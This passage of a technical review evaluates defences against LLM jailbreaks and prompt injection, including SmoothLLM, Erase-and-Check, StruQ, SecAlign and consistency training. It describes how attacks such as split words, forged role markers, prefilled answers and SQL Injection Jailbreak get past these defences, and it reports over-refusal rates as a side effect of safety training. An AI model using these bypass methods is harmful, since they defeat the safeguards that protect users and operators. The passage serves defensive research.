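SmoothLLM is poorly suited to split words because its random changes break up even more of the important words. Li, Wu and Liu saw the effect in the logit gap, which on Llama 3.1 averaged 16.5 for the unaltered requests, 9.6 for the copies that the model refused and 4.0 for those it answered. The vote blocked 88% of the requests on Llama 3.1 but only 50% on Qwen 2.5.

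SmoothLLM's success rate against the 200-version attack depends on which requests one counts. The software only held a vote if the model had refused the original request. The convention from the SmoothLLM paper counts only those requests. Li, Wu and Liu also calculated a rate over all 200, treating every request without a vote as a successful attack:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{k + (200 - n_r)}{200},$$

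where $n_r$ is the number of requests the model refused at first and $k$ is the number of those on which the attack later succeeded. On Llama 3.1, $n_r$ was 180 and $k$ was 10, which gives 5.6% by the first method and 15% by the second.

Li, Wu and Liu consider the second method correct for measuring the harm that reaches users. But a model can give a harmless answer without refusing. On Gemma 3, the second method counts 57 requests as successes because the model didn't refuse them at first. Without any defence, the attack produced harmful answers to only 28 of the 200 requests, so many of the 57 answers were presumably harmless.

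The true rate over all 200 requests should lie between two limits, one in which all the answers without a vote were harmful and one in which none were. In per cent:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM, first method | SmoothLLM, none harmful | SmoothLLM, all harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Mistral | 35.0 | 20.2 | 10.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
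| Qwen 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 40.5 |

SmoothLLM is better than no defence at both limits only on Llama 3.1. Judging the answers that never went to a vote would be enough to settle the question on the other models.

SmoothLLM also made four of the five models refuse fewer safe requests. Mistral, for example, refused 7.2% of them instead of 11.2%. This drop would be expected if random changes weaken refusals in general, so it may not be a benefit.

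### An audit of defences on fluent jailbreaks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM and five other defences on jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-plays. They ran 100 prompts from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused every prompt, Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%. The average compliance rate across the six models was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

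On Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defence caused the increase. Its random changes might well have weakened refusals, as they seem to have done with split words, but the evidence is weak. Chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time in a single comparison of 100 prompts, and this was the largest increase among 30 pairs of model and defence.

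Results for two other defences in the audit show that success rates can vary for reasons unrelated to the defence. A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability and passes the rest on unchanged. Erase-and-Check also only blocks or passes prompts, so neither defence can make a model more compliant. Yet the success rate rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma with the filter, and apparently from 0% to 11% on a DeepSeek model with Erase-and-Check. These increases must come from differences between runs or in the set-up, and part of the 14 points on Phi-4 could too.

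The audit didn't include copied markers, and its poor results for Erase-and-Check may not apply to them. This defence deletes tokens from the end of the prompt, up to a limit of $d$, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the software rejects the prompt. For a harmful request $P$ and any added text $S$ of at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. On average, therefore,

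$$\text{detection rate}(P + S) \;\ge\; \text{detection rate}(P).$$

This guarantee does not help against a role-play in which the harmful request runs through the whole text. For each prompt in the audit, the filter gave every shortened version the same verdict, so deleting the end made no difference.

SQL Injection Jailbreak has the structure the guarantee requires, because everything the attacker adds comes after the request. If $d$ is large enough to cover the added text, Erase-and-Check should detect the attack at least as often as its filter detects the request alone. This could take a lot of computation, because the added text is several sentences long and the filter has to run again for every token deleted.

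## Defences that train the model or separate its inputs

Someone who can train a model can go beyond filtering its input and teach it to ignore instructions in the wrong part of the input, or to refuse even after its answer has begun to comply. Researchers have tested two such defences, StruQ and its successor SecAlign, against forged role markers, but only in prompt injection. The other methods have been tested on split words, prefilled answers and reworded requests, so the evidence only suggests that they would help against copied markers.

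### A separate channel for data

StruQ is the closest equivalent of a prepared statement for a language model. The application supplies an instruction, such as "Rate this CV from 1 to 10", separately from the data, in this case the CV. A program called the front end joins them, placing reserved tokens before the instruction, the data and the answer. It also deletes any text in the data that spells out those tokens. Chen and colleagues repeat the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one such string can join the text on either side into a new one.

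The applicant then can't write a genuine role marker, but the CV could still contain an instruction in plain words. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned base models to ignore instructions in the data. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a false answer between made-up role markers before the added instruction. Examples without data stayed unchanged. The correct output was always the answer to the genuine instruction.

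The false answers imitate what Chen and colleagues call a completion attack. In the CV, the applicant would write a copied answer marker, a false score, a copied instruction marker and then "Print 10". This resembles SQL Injection Jailbreak, except that the forged answer is complete, because the attacker wants the model to start a new task rather than continue it.

They tested StruQ on 208 tasks with a planted instruction to print "Hacked!". The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

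| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged answer, exact markers | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Forged answer, most successful altered markers | 96 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| TAP (a second model rewrites the instruction) | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| GCG | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

The filter stops exact copies of the markers but lets most altered ones through, so the result for altered markers depends mainly on the training. That result is encouraging, since an inexact copy got past OpenAI's apparent filter on GPT-3.5.

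The false answers in the training data seem to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama without the front end, using six kinds of attack. The most successful attack worked 41% of the time on the undefended model, 16% after training with added instructions alone, 3% after training with false answers alone, and 0% after training with both. Training the model to reject any input with unfamiliar markers raised the rate to 70%.

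Reserved tokens made less difference. With the filter and the training in place, the most successful marker attack worked 1% of the time whether the genuine markers were reserved tokens or ordinary text.

### SecAlign

StruQ's training makes the right answer more probable but does not directly make the wrong one less so. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$, and raising the probability of one has little effect on most of the others. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore train on both answers. (Sizhe Chen is the first author of both papers.) For an input $x$ with a planted instruction, let $y_w$ be the answer to the genuine instruction and $y_l$ the answer to the planted one. They use DPO, which minimises

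$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ gives those of the same model before training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training favours one answer over the other. The loss falls when the probability of the genuine answer grows from its starting value by a larger factor than that of the planted answer.

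On Llama 3, the most successful computer-optimised attack worked 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Simpler attacks, including forged answers, never worked against SecAlign. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by only two to three points.

The defended model still doesn't reliably treat commands in its data as text to process. Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3 to simplify sentences that were themselves commands. In a sample of 50, the undefended model treated 16% as text to edit, compared with 52% with SecAlign. A later paper, *May I have your Attention?* (2025), presents attacks that are tailored to a model's architecture and break fine-tuned defences of this kind.

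### Labelling every token

In StruQ and SecAlign, role markers show where each part begins, but the tokens inside a part carry no label of their own. A role-aware model could receive a label with every token. One way is to add a role vector to the vector for each token:

$$v_i = e(t_i) + s(r_i),$$

where $e(t_i)$ represents the token and $s(r_i)$ represents its source, such as the user or the model. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) uses this idea. Chen and colleagues couldn't compare it with SecAlign because its developers had not released an official implementation. The StruQ paper suggests another change to the architecture, which is to block attention between the instruction and the data in the model's first layers.

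Labels could help against copied markers because the operator's software would label the whole forged opening as user text, whatever characters it contained. The model would still have to learn to rely on the labels more than on the style of the text. Labels would fail if a developer's program submitted forged earlier answers through an API, as in the MetaBreak tests on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The server would label those answers as the model's own unless it checked that the model had written them.

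### Why separation doesn't make a model refuse

StruQ and SecAlign assume that the instruction comes from someone trustworthy and only the data may be hostile. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harmful request is the instruction. The model would learn to ignore honest requests too if the operator put user messages in the data part, but it would be trained to follow harmful ones if they went in the instruction part.

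Both papers acknowledge this limit. Chen and colleagues add that StruQ doesn't suit chatbots, because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

Reserved markers and a filter could still stop the user from writing genuine role markers, but the model would depend on refusal training to decline the harmful request.

Results for GPT-4o mini illustrate the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. OpenAI trained the model with an instruction hierarchy, which gives system instructions priority over the user's and the user's priority over text from tools. When Chen and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output, with a sentence telling the model to ignore earlier ones, only 1% of the attacks worked. SQL Injection Jailbreak succeeded on 82% of requests to the same model, according to the keyword judge. The two tests differ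 too much to compare directly, but a hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and a jailbreak need not involve any conflict, since the user may be the only person giving instructions.

StruQ's use of forged answers in training is more promising against jailbreaks. Trainers could add copied markers and forged openings to harmful requests and train the model to refuse them. They would also need to include harmless requests with the same additions, paired with normal answers, or the model might learn to refuse any message that contains a marker. Trials with split words show how easily such training can make a model refuse too much.

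### Training on split words

If models fail to refuse requests with split words because their training data contains no such words, adding some should help. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* tested this with 55 fine-tuned versions of its five main models. Some training sets contained only intact requests. In others, half of the harmful requests had altered spelling, such as inserted spaces or digits in place of letters. Li, Wu and Liu trained the models with either supervised fine-tuning on refusals or DPO on pairs of refusals and harmful answers.

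They then tested each version with the same attack and safe requests they used for Llama Guard 3. The table compares the two methods at the same nominal training size, with altered spelling in the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, untrained | After DPO | After supervised | Safe requests refused, untrained | After DPO | After supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
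| Llama 3.1 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 66.8 |

No DPO setting made the models reliably safer, though DPO barely changed how often they refused safe requests. DPO clearly helped only on Mistral, and the size of the gain varied a lot. When Li, Wu and Liu repeated the training four times with different random seeds and fewer examples, the attack succeeded on 20%, 22%, 25% and 37% of requests. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, repeating the training with more examples brought no clear improvement. Li, Wu and Liu had too few examples to draw a conclusion about Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

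Supervised training made Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 much harder to attack, but both then refused two-thirds of the safe requests. Their resistance to jailbreaks may come partly from refusing more requests in general.

Li, Wu and Liu say that supervised training "closes" the attack on three of the five models, including Mistral. On Mistral, however, the number of successful attacks fell by only nine out of 200 requests. The evidence for including it comes mainly from a different test, which uses the logit gap.

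### A paired test on safe requests

The paired test shows whether a model has learned to recognise split harmful words or just refuses more. Li, Wu and Liu ran their space-inserting program on 50 harmful requests and 50 safe ones. For each set, they took the requests the model initially favoured refusing and counted how often the added spaces reversed that preference.

If the training had fixed the specific weakness, spaces should reverse fewer refusals of harmful requests but about as many mistaken refusals of safe ones. If both rates fall, the model has probably become more inclined to refuse whatever the request. The results for supervised training, in per cent, were:

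| Model | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, trained | Safe, untrained | Safe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 65.3 | 10.0 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 94.0 | 22.0 | 95.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.8 | 36.0 | 76.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 78.7 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 13.3 |

On Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 3, both rates collapsed. Repeating the test on Mistral and Gemma 3 with digits in place of letters gave the same result, so the collapse isn't specific to spaces.

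Qwen 3 is the only model in the table with the pattern expected from a specific repair. But attacks on it succeeded for only two fewer requests out of 200, so the repair had little practical effect.

Most of the change on Llama 3.1 may have come from exposure to many refusals rather than to split words. When Li, Wu and Liu trained the model on intact requests only, its reversal rate fell by 49 points on harmful requests and 55 on safe ones, compared with 55 and 68 points when the training included altered spelling. The model refused about two-thirds of safe requests in both cases.

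After a fifth as much supervised training, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 37% to 29.5%, and the model refused only three more of the 250 safe requests. This is some evidence that supervised training can help without making a model refuse everything, but the improvement is smaller than the disagreement between judges.

### The limit of low-rank fine-tuning

All 55 versions used low-rank fine-tuning, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction. For a square table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and columns, the new weights are

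$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, which was 16 in these trials. If $d$ is 4,096, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. It can change the table's output in at most 16 independent directions.

A simple correction may be enough to make a model refuse more often in general, but recognising thousands of broken-up words could need a more complex one. Li, Wu and Liu didn't test higher ranks or full fine-tuning, so their results don't rule out a repair specific to those words. But SecAlign worked well with a rank of 64, so low rank is not always an obstacle to safety training.

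### Refusing later in the answer

Another approach is to train the model to refuse even after an answer has started. Qi and colleagues' recovery training works well against short prefills but less well against long ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that this training didn't help Gemma 2 against AutoDAN, which succeeded on 94% of requests to the trained model and 92% to the original. This result may be a better guide than the prefill results to how well the training works against copied markers, because AutoDAN's text, like a copied marker, is in the user's message, before the real answer marker.

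The protection against prefills was also easy to lose. After 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the trained model's refusal rate with 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. Developers often fine-tune models, so they could remove the protection by accident.

Any-Depth Alignment, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on reinserted answer markers, needs no retraining. In one version, the software regularly inserts a marker into a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, and stops the real answer if the model continues the copy with a refusal. The other version stops the answer if a classifier detects harm at the inserted marker.

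The classifier version cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the safe requests in XSTest. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, even in long answers, because the software reuses the model's earlier computation. The user may still receive a few harmful tokens before the software stops the answer. The operator also needs access to the model's internal state, which some hosted services don't provide.

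None of the four jailbreaks copied role markers. SQL Injection Jailbreak might weaken the version that relies on a refusal, because the pattern rule tells the model to expect markers in the middle of its answer. The classifier version might be less affected, since it doesn't need the model to refuse. On a DeepSeek model, inserted markers often failed to produce a refusal after a harmful prefill, but the classifier still detected nearly all of these cases.

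### Giving the same answer to a disguised request

Consistency training uses a model's own refusals to teach it to refuse disguised requests. If the model refuses a harmful request when asked directly, trainers can teach it to respond in the same way when the request is disguised. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The "teacher" stays fixed and receives the direct request $x$. The "student" receives a disguised version $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer. For each token $y_t$ of that answer, they calculate

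$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

and train the student to reduce the difference. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.001, $\delta_1$ is about 6.4, and training makes that opening less likely.

An older method records the teacher's refusals in advance and trains the student to copy them. Han and colleagues compared the two on three models, with requests disguised as role-plays and other fictions. Both methods nearly eliminated successes on a fixed set of jailbreaks. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. It succeeded on about 97% of requests to the undefended models and at most about 1% with the new method. With the older method, it succeeded on 12% for one Qwen 3 model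 and 4% for another. (Elsewhere, the paper gives conflicting figures for the older method.)

The older method also left OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with single-digit scores on three tests of general ability, while the new method preserved much more of the model's ability.

This kind of training could easily use copied markers, because the attack keeps the original request whole. The teacher would receive the request alone, and the student would receive it with the pattern rule, the copied markers and the forged opening. Han and colleagues didn't try this. This training could only work on a model that refuses direct requests, so it would do little for the Mistral model that complied with most of them.

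### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helped a small Qwen 3 model decode altered spelling, cutting the attack success rate from 5.5% to 1.5%. In 99% of the refusals that Li, Wu and Liu analysed, the written reasoning included explicit discussion of safety.

They also asked two models without built-in reasoning to analyse each of 50 altered requests before answering. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, but the instruction didn't help Llama, whose rate fell from 70% to 64%, a difference of only three requests.

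Reasoning was also a weak defence against reworded requests. Han and colleagues tested the larger of their two Qwen 3 models with reasoning on, yet the fixed set of jailbreaks still succeeded 38% of the time before consistency training. The rate was 32% for the smaller model, which they tested without reasoning.

When a prompt contains copied role markers, a reasoning model could notice that the user wrote what appears to be the start of the model's answer. But an attacker can also forge the model's reasoning, as Ye and colleagues did.
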